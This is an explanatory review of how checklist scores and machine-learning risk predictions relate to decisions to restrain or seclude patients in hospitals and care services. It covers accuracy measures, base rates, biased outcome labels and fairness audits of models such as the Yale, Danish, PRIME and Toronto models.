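# Automated risk predictions and the decision to restrain people in care

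## Restraint, risk alerts and the steps between them

Staff in hospitals, care homes and disability services sometimes limit a person's freedom to prevent harm. They may hold the person, fasten straps, give a sedating drug or lock a door. Many of these services also try to predict who will become violent or agitated, or fall, so that staff can act early. Nurses make some of these predictions with a short checklist, and computer programs make others from the patient's records. Staff receive both kinds of prediction as risk alerts, which are scores or messages indicating that a person is likely to become violent or agitated, or to fall, within a stated time. After the same alert, one nurse may sit down with the patient and another may lock the patient in a room. The choice depends partly on how good the prediction is and partly on whether anyone looks at the person before acting.

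### Forms of restraint and seclusion

Restraint means limiting a person's movement. In physical restraint, staff hold the person with their hands or bodies, and in mechanical restraint they use belts, straps or other devices. Chemical restraint, the use of drugs to control behaviour, is the hardest form to identify because the same injection can also be ordinary treatment. The US federal rule for hospitals (*Condition of participation*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) counts a drug as restraint when staff use it to manage behaviour or restrict movement and it is not a standard treatment or dosage for the patient's condition. *Functional, Contextual, and Interventional Drivers of Formal Coercion in Acute Mental Health* (Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked every as-needed injection of a psychiatric drug into muscle, because such an injection can be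 restrictive whatever the reason for it.

Seclusion means confining a person alone in a room they cannot leave. The term "restrictive practices" covers restraint, seclusion and other measures that limit freedom, such as a ban on leaving the ward.

Published restraint figures depend heavily on what researchers count as restraint. *Prevalence, Risk Factors and Outcomes Associated with Physical Restraint in Acute Medical Inpatients* (Spennato, Lerjen and colleagues, 2023) reports at least one restraint in 6.4% of 11,979 admissions to the medical wards of a Swiss hospital. But 73% of the measures were sensor mats, which raise an alarm when a patient gets up and do not hold the patient in place. A count of belts alone would have been far lower.

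### Where staff use them, and why

*Seclusion and restraint*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, reports that staff on acute psychiatric wards in Australia's public hospitals physically restrained patients 15,912 times in 2024–25, used mechanical restraint 963 times and secluded patients 11,130 times. Seclusion lasted six hours on average, but the average was 35 hours in forensic services, which mainly treat people whose illness has led to an offence or the suspicion of one. Of 138 hospitals, 24 had no seclusion, while the highest rate was 32 episodes per 1,000 bed days. Differences in patients may explain some of that variation.

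General hospitals restrain people too. Thomann, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in restraint use between hospitals*, studied 29,477 patients in 140 Swiss and Austrian hospitals and found that staff had restrained 8.7% of them within the previous 30 days, on a broad definition that included seclusion and rapid sedation. Patients who depended completely on others for care had almost 40 times the odds of restraint of patients who were fully independent. Patient characteristics, guidelines and staff training explained 24% of the variation in the researchers' model, and adding the patient's hospital raised this to 55%. Hospitals can therefore respond quite differently to similar patients, even without automated predictions.

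Staff give different reasons for restraint in different settings. In intensive care they want to stop patients from pulling out life-supporting devices, and *Factors affecting nursing practice of patient physical restraint among nurses* puts restraint rates there at about seven to eight times those of general wards in the United States and Canada. In care homes the usual reason is falls. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of research from several countries, found 13 studies that gave falls as the main reason, ahead of wandering (seven) and agitation (six). It also lists staff shortages and relatives' worries. Thomann and colleagues note a lack of evidence that restraint prevents falls or interrupted treatment. Restraint can also injure people.

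On average in 2024–25, disability services in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) used regulated restrictive practices on 15,583 participants and unauthorised ones on 5,613. These are the regulator's figures, published in the Australian National Audit Office report *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission's use of regulatory tools and oversight of restrictive practices*.

Staff on psychiatric wards often restrain patients when there has been no violence. Daguman and colleagues cite a 15-year Finnish study in which the most common reasons for seclusion and restraint were agitation and disorientation without any violence or threat.

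### Checklist scores

A checklist score is a risk score that staff work out from a few observed behaviours. Two checklists recur throughout the research on psychiatric wards. The older is the Brøset Violence Checklist (BVC), which dates from 1995 and which, by the count of *Short-term risk assessment in the long term* (2023), services in more than 20 countries have used. Its form, by Linaker, Bush Iversen and colleagues (2000), in *The Brøset Violence Checklist*, has six items:

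- confused: obviously disorientated, perhaps unaware of time, place or person
- irritable: easily annoyed, or unable to tolerate other people
- boisterous: overtly loud, for example slamming doors or shouting
- verbally threatening: an outburst intended to intimidate, going beyond a raised voice
- physically threatening: an aggressive stance, a raised fist, a grab at someone's clothing
- attacking objects: throwing things, hitting windows, smashing furniture

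On every shift, staff give one point for each behaviour they see. For a patient they know well, only an increase over that person's normal behaviour counts, so someone who has long been confused scores 0 for confusion. The total runs from 0 to 6. A score of 0 means a small risk, and 1 or 2 a moderate risk that calls for preventive measures. A score above 2 means a very high risk, and staff should also plan how to manage possible violence. The form does not specify the measures or mention restraint, so local policy determines what staff do. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention* (Simon, 2026) describes a Michigan psychiatric hospital where a moderate score should prompt closer observation or de-escalation (calming a person without force, by talk, distraction or a change of surroundings), and a high score should prompt immediate safety planning.

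The second checklist is the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA). Nurses usually complete it once a day, and it gives a forecast for the next 24 hours, as Swinburne University of Technology, the Australian university that hosts it, explains. On the rating form by Daffern and Ogloff (2019), staff mark whether each of seven items was present over the previous 24 hours:

- irritability
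- impulsivity: dramatic swings in mood or demeanour
- unwillingness to follow directions: anger when staff ask the person to keep to treatment or ward routine
- sensitivity to perceived provocation: a tendency to see other people's actions as deliberate and harmful
- easily angered when staff deny a request or ask the person to wait
- negative attitudes: antisocial beliefs that may relate to violence
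- verbal threats

The total runs from 0 to 7, where 0 is low risk, 1–3 moderate and 4–7 high. According to Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*, the instrument's developers regard 4 as high enough to require immediate intervention. Some services use different bands. *Low-Dose Clozapine Reduces Aggression in Violent Substance Use Disorder Patients* describes a treatment centre in Doha that counts 0–1 as low, so a score of 1 is low risk there but moderate risk on the original form. Swinburne University of Technology's *DASA Annotated Bibliography 2025* (2025) summarises a study in which five emergency departments scored patients on arrival and used a fourth band, "imminent".

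The DASA form gives no guidance on what staff should do at each risk level. *A Clinical Decision Support System to Prevent Aggression and Reduce Restrictive Practices* (Griffith, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) tested a computerised version with a protocol that does. At low risk, the protocol recommends distraction and one-to-one engagement, and advises against as-needed medication and "limit setting", which means restating the rules. At moderate risk, it adds verbal de-escalation and advises against reassurance and limit setting, because earlier research had linked some interventions to more aggression at particular risk levels. At high risk, it does not advise against any intervention, so staff have the widest choice when they are likely to be most worried.

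A patient can score high on either checklist without making a threat. A patient who is confused, irritable and loud reaches 3 on the BVC. On the DASA, any four of the first six items are enough for a high score, and two of those six describe how a patient reacts when staff give an instruction or refuse a request.

### Scores from software

Software calculates a score differently, using patterns in the records of past patients. Developers first collect these records, which include age, type of admission, earlier incidents and sometimes the text of nursing notes. For each patient or stay, they add an outcome label, which shows whether the event they want to predict took place. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until patients who had the event tend to receive higher scores than patients who did not. In a "random forest", for instance, the program builds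 many decision trees, each of which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, and combines their answers. Developers should then test the model on records that it did not learn from. Once in use, the program applies the patterns it found to a new patient's record to compute a score.

The datasets can be very large. Wong, Sapre and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence*, developed their model from 3,048,780 emergency visits. Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment Using Routinely Collected Clinical Notes*, used notes that staff at two Dutch psychiatric institutions had written as part of their normal work.

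The outcome a model is trained to predict may differ from the event that staff care about, and this deserves more attention than it usually gets. A Danish team led by Danielsen trained a random forest to predict mechanical restraint. Staff decide when to use restraint, so a high score from such a model means that the patient resembles people whom staff restrained in the past, whether or not those people were dangerous.

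A checklist also requires someone to have observed the patient, whereas a program can produce a score from the record alone, even if nobody on the current shift has met the patient.

### Five steps from alert to action

Between the prediction and the patient there are five steps.

1. Score: nurses add up a checklist, or a program computes a number from the record.
2. Threshold: the service or the developer chooses the score at which staff should take notice. A lower threshold catches more of the people who will become violent and also flags more of those who will not.
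3. Message: the score reaches staff as a coloured band, a pop-up or an item at handover, sometimes with a recommended response.
4. Human assessment: someone goes to the person, watches and talks, and works out what is behind the behaviour.
5. Response: staff talk, distract, observe more closely, medicate, restrain, seclude, or leave the person alone.

An independent check fits naturally at the fourth step. In such a check, the assessor assesses the person using facts other than the alert, without adopting its conclusion. A nurse who reads "high risk", goes to the patient and finds that he is shouting because he is in pain has made an independent check. Rereading the notes from which the program drew its score does not count, nor does accepting the label and considering only which response to use.

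Reassessing the patient is also the easiest step to skip. In the Melbourne hospital where Griffith and colleagues ran their trial, nurses entered scores at 1 p.m. and the next shift consulted the recommendations when choosing what to do. Nurses can reassess the patient before acting under that arrangement, but a busy nurse can go straight from the recommendation to the response.

Some checking can happen earlier. On the Finnish ward that Kaunomäki and colleagues studied, the nurses on duty agreed each DASA score together, with a psychiatrist when one was available. This guards against one person's dislike of a patient, although the whole group may share the same impression. Low scores need checking too. Simon reports that of 107 injuries to staff at the Michigan hospital in spring 2023, 40 involved a patient with a BVC score of 0. In some cases staff had entered the score only after the incident.

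Staff can respond to a high score in different ways. Following 217 high scores on the Finnish ward, staff gave as-needed medication by mouth 134 times, used seclusion 63 times and held a focused discussion with the patient 43 times, often combining measures. They recorded no intervention after 19 of the scores.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a ward scores 100 patients and 10 of them become violent in the next 24 hours. The numbers in this table are invented.

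| | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is how often the event happens in the whole group, here 10 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the alert flagged, 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom the alert did not flag, 72 of 90, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the alert flagged, 18 of 90, or 20%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event, 7 of 25, or 28%.

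False positive rate and positive predictive value are easily confused. A false positive rate of 20% means that the tool flags 20% of the patients who do not become violent. In the table, 18 of the 25 alerts are wrong, which is 72%. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which falls as the event becomes rarer. If only 20 of 1,000 patients become violent, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tool flags 14 people correctly and 196 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is under 7%.

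Researchers most often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the event above a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds and does not depend on the base rate, so a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms. For example, *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems* (Tamayo Velasquez, Chang and Waddell, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for the Danish restraint model, with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 94%. The model's positive predictive value was 8.1%, so about 92 of every 100 alerts were false. Those figures imply a base rate of roughly 1 in 100.

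High enough specificity can prevent this result even when events are rare. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Brøset Violence Checklist as predictor of violence*, staff in Danish forensic psychiatry made 139,579 BVC ratings over two years and recorded 419 violent incidents. At the usual cut-off of 3, sensitivity was 65.6% and specificity 99.7%. If each incident corresponds to one rating, violence followed about four in ten high scores, compared with 3 in 1,000 ratings overall.

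### Forecasts and present danger

Even a correct forecast gives the risk over a period of time. In the table above, a flagged patient has a 28% chance of becoming violent at some point in the next day. If that risk is spread evenly over 24 hours, the chance in any single hour, including the one in which the alert arrives, is little more than 1 in 100. The score also counts earlier behaviour, so a patient who made threats at breakfast can still score for them at 1 p.m., when he is asleep.

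Staff learn of immediate danger by looking, not from a forecast. The US hospital rule permits restraint or seclusion only to ensure someone's "immediate physical safety", and only when staff have determined that less restrictive measures are ineffective. A forecast for the next 24 hours cannot establish either condition, but it can give staff a reason to go to the patient early, while there is still time for talk and distraction to work. Similarly, a high fall-risk score for the coming day is a reason for a nurse to check on a patient more often, whereas an alarm from a sensor mat means that the patient may be getting out of bed at that moment.

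## Tests of prediction models on past records

Researchers usually test a prediction model on the records of patients who left the hospital long ago. They compute the score each patient would have had and compare it with what happened next. Staff never saw these scores, so the test measures how well the model sorts patients by risk, but not what staff would have done with an alert.

### The Yale emergency department model

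Wong and colleagues ran a test of this kind at Yale, using three million visits by adults to nine hospital emergency departments in the north-eastern United States between 2015 and 2022. They built the model with data from eight of the hospitals. They kept the ninth, an urban hospital with about 610,000 visits, for an external test, which is a test on patients from a place whose data was not used in training.

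They began with 682 variables, after removing some that would have revealed the outcome, such as the type of restraint and the length of stay. They then compared three kinds of model, using the 20, 50, 100 or 200 most useful variables. The best model used 50 variables and gradient-boosted decision trees, which are built one after another so that each corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. The most important variables were the number of previous emergency visits, the first vital signs, medical history, the urgency category, the patient's main complaint, and the number of times staff had previously sedated or restrained the patient.

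At the ninth hospital the model had an AUC of 0.94. Only about 1% of visits there involved the event. A high AUC is easier to reach than it seems when an event is that rare, because most patients in an emergency department are plainly at low risk. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the model reached this figure by screening out patients without the event and was weaker at finding those with it.

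They therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.41. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so the area is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random ranking would score about 0.01 here, the same as the base rate, and a perfect model would score 1.

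The researchers published the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value at ten thresholds. For 10,000 visits with 100 events, five of those thresholds would give roughly the following results.

| Risk threshold | Events flagged | False flags | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44 | 103 | 56 |
| 0.20 | 31 | 27 | 69 |
| 0.30 | 26 | 11 | 74 |
| 0.50 | 21 | 2 | 79 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 0 | 81 |

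Wong and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 0.60 to 0.70 could help staff focus their attention. Nearly every alert would then be correct, but staff would get no warning of about four events in five. They also report a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who have no event) of 99% at every threshold. A hospital that never flagged anyone would also score 99%, since 99% of visits have no event.

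Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.98 lowers sensitivity only from 21% to 17%. The program therefore correctly predicted about one event in six with near certainty, which is unusual in forecasts of human behaviour. Some patients may come in so often, and receive a sedative so regularly, that the next time is easy to predict. Or one of the predictors may contain information entered after the restraint order, which would make the test easier than the real task. The article does not specify when during a visit the program would compute its score, so it is hard to tell.

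### Restraint orders as the outcome label

The Yale records contained no direct measure of agitation, so the researchers counted a visit as an agitation event if a clinician had ordered restraint for violent behaviour, a sedative injected into a muscle, or both. Of these visits, 65.2% involved sedation alone, 12.8% restraint alone and 22.0% both. The researchers did not count restraint for medical reasons, such as stopping a patient from pulling out a breathing tube.

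This choice is practical because clinicians at these hospitals almost always enter an order when they restrain or sedate someone, whereas nobody writes down every episode of shouting or pacing. But the label records what staff decided to do, as it does in the Danish restraint model.

Two patients may shout and pace in exactly the same way. A doctor orders an injection for the first, while a nurse takes the second to a quiet room, where he settles. In the training data, only the first visit counts as an agitation event. The model learns whatever distinguishes patients like the first from patients like the second, so if staff have tended to inject people with a certain diagnosis or history, that diagnosis or history will raise the score. The model's predictions can therefore reproduce past practice. Thomann and colleagues found that the hospital itself accounts for much of the variation in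 restraint, which suggests that this effect could be large.

Using earlier restraint as a predictor makes the problem worse. Once staff have restrained a patient, justifiably or not, he has a higher score at his next visit. If that score makes staff quicker to restrain him again, the new order raises his later scores further. Wong and colleagues instead think that earlier restraint and sedation may mark patients who are prone to more severe agitation, and they cite research in which past violence predicted later agitation. Both explanations may be true. Data on orders cannot distinguish between them, because that would require a record of the patient's behaviour made independently of the decision to restrain.

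The same label also gives a misleading measure of success. In an invented example, a program flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would be restrained or sedated unless staff intervened early. On one ward, staff go to all 100 early and calm 20 of the 30. The record shows 10 events and 90 false alarms, so the positive predictive value has dropped from 30% to 10% because the alerts helped staff prevent 20 events. On another ward, staff respond to the same alerts by injecting 60 of the 100 patients. The record shows at least 60 events, and the positive predictive value has risen to at least 60%, although at least 30 of those patients needed no injection. A hospital that judged the program by its accuracy after launch would conclude that it worked better on the second ward. If the developers retrained the model on the new records, its predictions would reflect the second ward's use of injections.

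### Danish models and other forecasts of staff decisions

Some researchers have tried to predict restraint itself. *Predicting mechanical restraint of psychiatric inpatients by applying machine learning* (Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues, 2019) covers 8,869 admissions of 5,050 patients. Staff had mechanically restrained 100 patients between one hour and three days after admission. The model's AUC was 0.87, but this estimate is uncertain because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.93). Nine of the ten strongest predictors came from the text of clinical notes. Daguman and colleagues report that the most important predictor was involuntary admission, which is itself a decision by an institution.

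The Danish team wanted to reduce restraint. In an Aarhus University announcement, *Big data can spot psychiatric inpatients*, Hansen (2019) describes plans for an early warning system to help staff find patients who could benefit from more intensive treatment. The label suits that purpose quite well, since patients whom staff are likely to restrain are worth visiting early.

Later work in the same region dealt with part of the problem, although the label is still a staff decision. In *CARE-ML*, a master's thesis, Brødbæk and Kolding wrote software that predicts at 6 a.m. on each day of an admission whether staff will use physical, chemical or mechanical restraint within 48 hours. They left out patients whom staff had restrained in the year before admission, and they dropped all days after the first restraint. Only about 12% of the admissions with coercion in their data involved a single instance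 of restraint, so a model given the first instance would look accurate simply by predicting more. With these exclusions, the software has to identify patients before anyone has restrained them.

In *A Risk Prediction Model for Physical Restraints Among Older Chinese Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a similar model for long-term care facilities. According to Daguman and colleagues, cognitive impairment was a leading predictor. The model in *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025) predicted better when it included the text of clinical notes, particularly over shorter periods. The review by Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues groups restraint and seclusion with self-harm and violence as "adverse events". This grouping is reasonable for counting harm to patients, but a model trained on it would use a single score to predict both what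 patients do and what staff do to them.

### Violence itself as the outcome label

Menger and colleagues used reports of violent incidents, which staff at both of their Dutch institutions had to file. They counted an admission as violent if there was at least one incident of violent or threatening behaviour towards another person, including verbal threats, between the end of the first 24 hours and the end of the fourth week. The program took notes from the four weeks before admission to the end of the first day and converted them into a list of numbers representing the words and their context. A second procedure then searched for the boundary that best separated violent from non-violent admissions.

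At the first site, an academic hospital in Utrecht, 290 of 3,189 admissions involved violence. The program flagged 285 admissions, of which 97 (about one in three) involved violence, and it missed the other 193 violent admissions. Its AUC was 0.80. Menger and colleagues compared this with other research, in which trained psychiatrists reached 0.70 and psychiatrists in training 0.52. The patients were different, so the comparison is loose.

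Restrictive practices can affect a forecast even with this label. Menger and colleagues also listed the terms in the notes most consistently associated with later violence. Most were unsurprising, such as "aggressive" and "angry", but the Utrecht list included "emergency medication" and the list from the second site, near Rotterdam, included "seclusion room". Incident reports are also incomplete, because wards may differ in what they report and no one files a report for an incident that a nurse prevents.

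Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, went further in separating the outcome from the response. They studied 346 patients with schizophrenia in Liaoning, China. Two psychiatrists independently read each patient's full record and marked any physical violence against people or property, including gestures such as a raised fist. They settled disagreements by reviewing the record together. They did not count insults, verbal threats or refusal of medication, and under this definition an injection was not evidence of violence.

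The psychiatrists classed 123 of the 346 patients as violent. The model combined a score from the patient's history with a score from weekly nursing observations, and reached an AUC of 0.87, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 84%. The test group had only about 100 patients. The two psychiatrists relied on ward staff's notes in the same records that supplied some of the predictors, so their judgement was not fully independent. Psychiatrists could not read the records of three million emergency visits, but a hospital could have them read a sample to estimate how often restraint orders and violence do not coincide.

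### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose an emergency department has 10,000 visits, 1% of which involve the event, and uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The tool flags 80 of the 100 visits with the event and 495 of the 9,900 without it, so its positive predictive value is about 14%.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

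Here that gives (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ [(0.80 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.99)] = 0.008 ÷ 0.0575, or 0.139. The next table shows the results for the same tool at different base rates.

| Base rate | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

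Real settings cover most of this range. The base rate was about 1% in the Yale and Danish studies and 8% to 9% in the Dutch one. *Self- and Other-Directed Aggressive Behavior and Safety Measures* (Di Lorenzo, Mordenti and colleagues, 2026) found that 29% of patients on an acute psychiatric ward in Modena, Italy, were aggressive towards themselves or others during their stay. The length of the forecast explains part of the difference, because far fewer patients become aggressive on a given day than over a whole admission. The base rate is therefore lower for warnings that cover only the next 24 hours.

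A tool that does well on one ward can produce mostly false alarms in a department where violence is rarer. With the sensitivity and specificity that Meng and colleagues report, about 72% of alerts would be correct in a group like theirs, where 36% of patients were violent. In an emergency department where 1% of patients are violent, under 5% of alerts would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. For half of all alerts to be correct there, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

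How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what staff do when they receive one. Wong and colleagues used "net benefit", which is the number of correct flags minus a weighted number of false ones. The threshold sets the weight, which at 0.10 is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, so nine false flags cancel out one correct flag. In 10,000 visits, the Yale model's 44 correct and 103 false flags at that threshold give a net benefit of about 33 correct flags. Flagging nobody would give zero, and flagging everyone would give a large negative number.

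By that measure the model is worth using, but the weight of one-ninth is an assumption about how much harm a false alarm does. The harm may be even less if a nurse responds to each alert by spending five minutes with the patient, but it is much greater if a doctor responds with an injection. An alert can therefore be accurate enough to justify a conversation but much too inaccurate to justify sedation. On the Yale figures, the net benefit disappears once a false alarm counts for more than about 0.43 times as much as a correct alert.

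### PRIME at Waypoint

*Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a newer model that makes daily forecasts for psychiatric inpatients. The team developed it from records at the Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care, a large psychiatric hospital in Ontario, Canada. PRIME is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from one step to the next. It uses up to seven days of a patient's record, including diagnoses, medication, sleep, meals, vital signs and earlier incidents, to estimate the chance of an adverse event in the next 24 hours. Adverse events include self-harm, suicide attempts, aggression and violence towards others.

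The researchers trained the final version on data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on data from January to August 2024. The test data covered 900 patients and 48,313 encounters, divided into 24-hour periods, with 2,106 recorded events. The researchers give the AUC as 0.83 in some places and 0.81 in others. Recall was about 0.3, so PRIME missed roughly seven events in ten. It also performed worse for some racial groups than for others. The researchers report no positive predictive value, so a ward manager cannot work out how many of the alerts would be false.

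In an earlier test, on patients the researchers had held back from training, recall was 0.74 and the AUC was 0.87. Recall then fell much more steeply than AUC. Recall, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, so a different threshold might account for some of its drop, but the article doesn't explain it.

The AUC for the out-of-time test, in which the researchers trained the model on data from 2020–2022 and tested it on data from 2023, is also inconsistent. It is 0.72 in the text and 0.85 in the results table. An AUC of 0.85 would mean that the model keeps nearly all its accuracy in a later year, while 0.72 would mean that it loses a good deal. The table also lists 0.72 as the recall of a closely related model, so the figure in the text may be a copying error.

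Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the calibration as strong, meaning that the predicted risks matched how often events happened. They support this partly with a Brier score of 0.036. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and lower is better. But when events are rare, almost any model that predicts low risks gets a low score. A program that gave every patient the same risk of 4.4%, the approximate base rate in the 2024 data, would score about 0.042. PRIME's score is around 14% lower than that.

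In the 2024 data, 266 of the 900 patients accounted for all the incidents, and a history of incidents was among the more influential predictors. Staff know least about patients with no incidents in the training data, and a warning would be most useful for this group. PRIME's AUC for these patients was 0.62. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this performance strong, but it is only a little better than guessing.

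Dolatabadi and colleagues also compared PRIME with the DASA, a checklist Waypoint already used, and reported an AUC of 0.81 for PRIME and 0.61 for the DASA. The comparison is uneven because the DASA is meant to predict only aggression, while the test counted every kind of adverse event. A patient who harmed himself after a calm day therefore counted as a failure of the DASA. They recognise this, and note that other studies have found AUCs of 0.61 to 0.82 for the DASA.

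The researchers reduced DASA scores to two groups, "no risk" (0 or 1) and "at risk" (2 or higher), which may have put the checklist at a further disadvantage. If they calculated the AUC from those two groups, a patient scoring 2 ranked the same as a patient scoring 7, and the DASA lost much of the information it normally provides. A fairer test would use the full DASA score and count only aggression. PRIME might still do better in that test, but even in the published comparison it did better in only 40 of 63 subgroups, defined by how many incidents patients had in the past and during the test.

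### Performance in other hospitals

A model can also lose accuracy when it is used at a different hospital. Menger and colleagues tested this by exchanging models between their two sites. At the Utrecht hospital, the AUC fell from 0.80 with the local model to 0.72 with the Rotterdam model. At the Rotterdam hospital, it fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the imported model flagged 33 violent admissions and 213 non-violent ones. About 13% of its alerts were therefore correct, at a hospital where 8% of all admissions involved violence. The hospitals were in the same country and their notes were in the same language, but the patients differed in age and diagnosis, and staff presumably differed in what they wrote down.

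The Yale model held up much better at its ninth hospital, but that hospital belongs to the same health system as the others and may share their record-keeping and restraint policies. Because the outcome label is a clinical order, a hospital with different practices would be a harder and more informative test. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that PRIME would need retraining and new validation before another hospital used it.

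Most developers have not tested their models on data from elsewhere. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of 40 models. Eight of the studies were about violence among inpatients, and most of the rest were about crime. Only three studies tested a model on external data, and one of those reported that the model generalised poorly. The published AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only eight studies reported calibration.

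Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of the 38 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers analysed their data. In six studies the predictors may have been part of the definition of the outcome, so the model may have been given some of the information it was meant to predict. Small samples were a more common weakness. Under the guideline the reviewers applied, a model of this type should have at least 20 events for every variable, so that it does not fit the peculiarities of a few patients. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten events per variable.

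## Which patients are wrongly flagged

A model with a low overall error rate can still make many of its errors on particular groups of patients. Researchers check for this with an audit, in which they split the test results by race, sex, housing or route into hospital and compare the error rates. Such audits are rare in violence prediction. When a Toronto team announced one in *Predictive care* (2023), it knew of no earlier study of which patients were overrepresented among the false positives. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend none of the models in their review for use, but they did not collect data on accuracy by group.

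### The Toronto audit

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* used coded records, without the text of notes, for 17,703 patients who received acute care at a large psychiatric hospital between January 2016 and May 2022. The data covered 42,719 observation days, or about 2.4 per patient. A random forest predicted aggressive incidents best, with an AUC of 0.81.

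The researchers then tested the Toronto model for "equalized odds", which requires a model to have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity in every group. The model did not meet this standard. Its false positive rate was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men, for people whom the police had brought to emergency care, and for people in unstable or supportive housing. When the researchers combined race and gender, Middle Eastern men had the highest rate.

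As an invented example of such a gap, the false alert rate might be 5% in one group and 10% in another. Over 1,000 patient-days without aggression in each group, staff would then receive 50 false alerts about the first and 100 about the second. Because the rate applies to each day, a longer stay brings more chances of a false alert. If daily alerts were independent, the chance of at least one false alert in ten calm days would be 40% in the first group and 65% in the second. In reality, facts such as a police admission stay in the record throughout, so the false alerts would probably affect fewer people but flag each of them repeatedly.

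A higher false positive rate does not by itself prove that a model is unfair. In another invented example, staff record aggression on 5% of days in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, the model predicts 60% of events, and a quarter of its alerts are correct.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with aggression | 50 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 60 |
| False alerts | 90 | 180 |
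| Days without aggression | 950 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 9.5% | 20% |

Alerts are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a calm patient in group B is twice as likely to be flagged. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot have the same sensitivity, positive predictive value and false positive rate in both, so someone has to decide which matters most. If an alert may lead to restraint, there is a good case for prioritizing the false positive rate, because it measures how often people who would have harmed nobody are flagged.

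The base rates also depend on what staff write down. If staff report shouting as an incident when the patient is Black but not when the patient is White, some alerts about Black patients that would otherwise count as false would count as correct, and the audit would understate the gap.

Nobody acted on the Toronto model's scores, so the audit cannot show whether staff would have followed false alerts more readily for some groups than for others. It also contains no evidence that a false alert led to anyone being restrained.

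### Nurses' ratings at the same hospital

How much these gaps count against the model depends on how well staff predict violence without it. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared nurses' DASA ratings with later violent incidents at the same hospital over the same period, using records of 7,424 patients and 12,650 stays. Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024) reports that the ratings matched the outcome in 76% of cases, most often because a low rating preceded a stay without violence. The ratings were much less accurate for Black patients, people who arrived with the police and people in supportive or unstable housing.

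Male patients were more likely than female patients to be wrongly flagged, meaning that nurses rated them as high risk but they did not become violent. Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than White patients. After adjustment for all the factors together, which estimates the effect of each one among patients who are alike in the others, the associations with race and gender shrank or were no longer statistically significant. But patients whom the police had brought in were still 2.14 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those who came by themselves (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). The differences by diagnosis were even larger, and patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders were about three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with depression or anxiety.

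Even with the adjusted result, Black patients receive more wrong ratings if the police bring them in more often and nurses overrate the people the police bring in. The adjustment only shows that the wrong ratings arise in this way. Race can influence how the police act. *Stigma, race, and testimonial injustice in mental health detention* draws on interviews with professionals in England, one of whom recalls a man who shouted that he would not go to hospital. Two officers burst in and tried to restrain him, which the professional thought unnecessary. One officer radioed for help with "a big Black man resisting", and 15 officers eventually came. Interviews cannot show how common such cases are, but a man who reaches hospital this way has a police admission on his record.

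Arrival with the police is not an item on the DASA, so it can raise the score only through the seven behaviours that nurses rate. A nurse who knows about the police may see a threat in ordinary irritability, and Dharma and colleagues worry about clinicians using police involvement as a cue. Or a person whom officers have just forced into hospital may really be irritable and unwilling to follow directions, but not about to hit anyone. Arrival with the police was also among the factors most strongly associated with a high score in a study of 159,154 emergency visits with a DASA score, according to a summary in Swinburne University of Technology's bibliography. That study did not establish how often violence followed.

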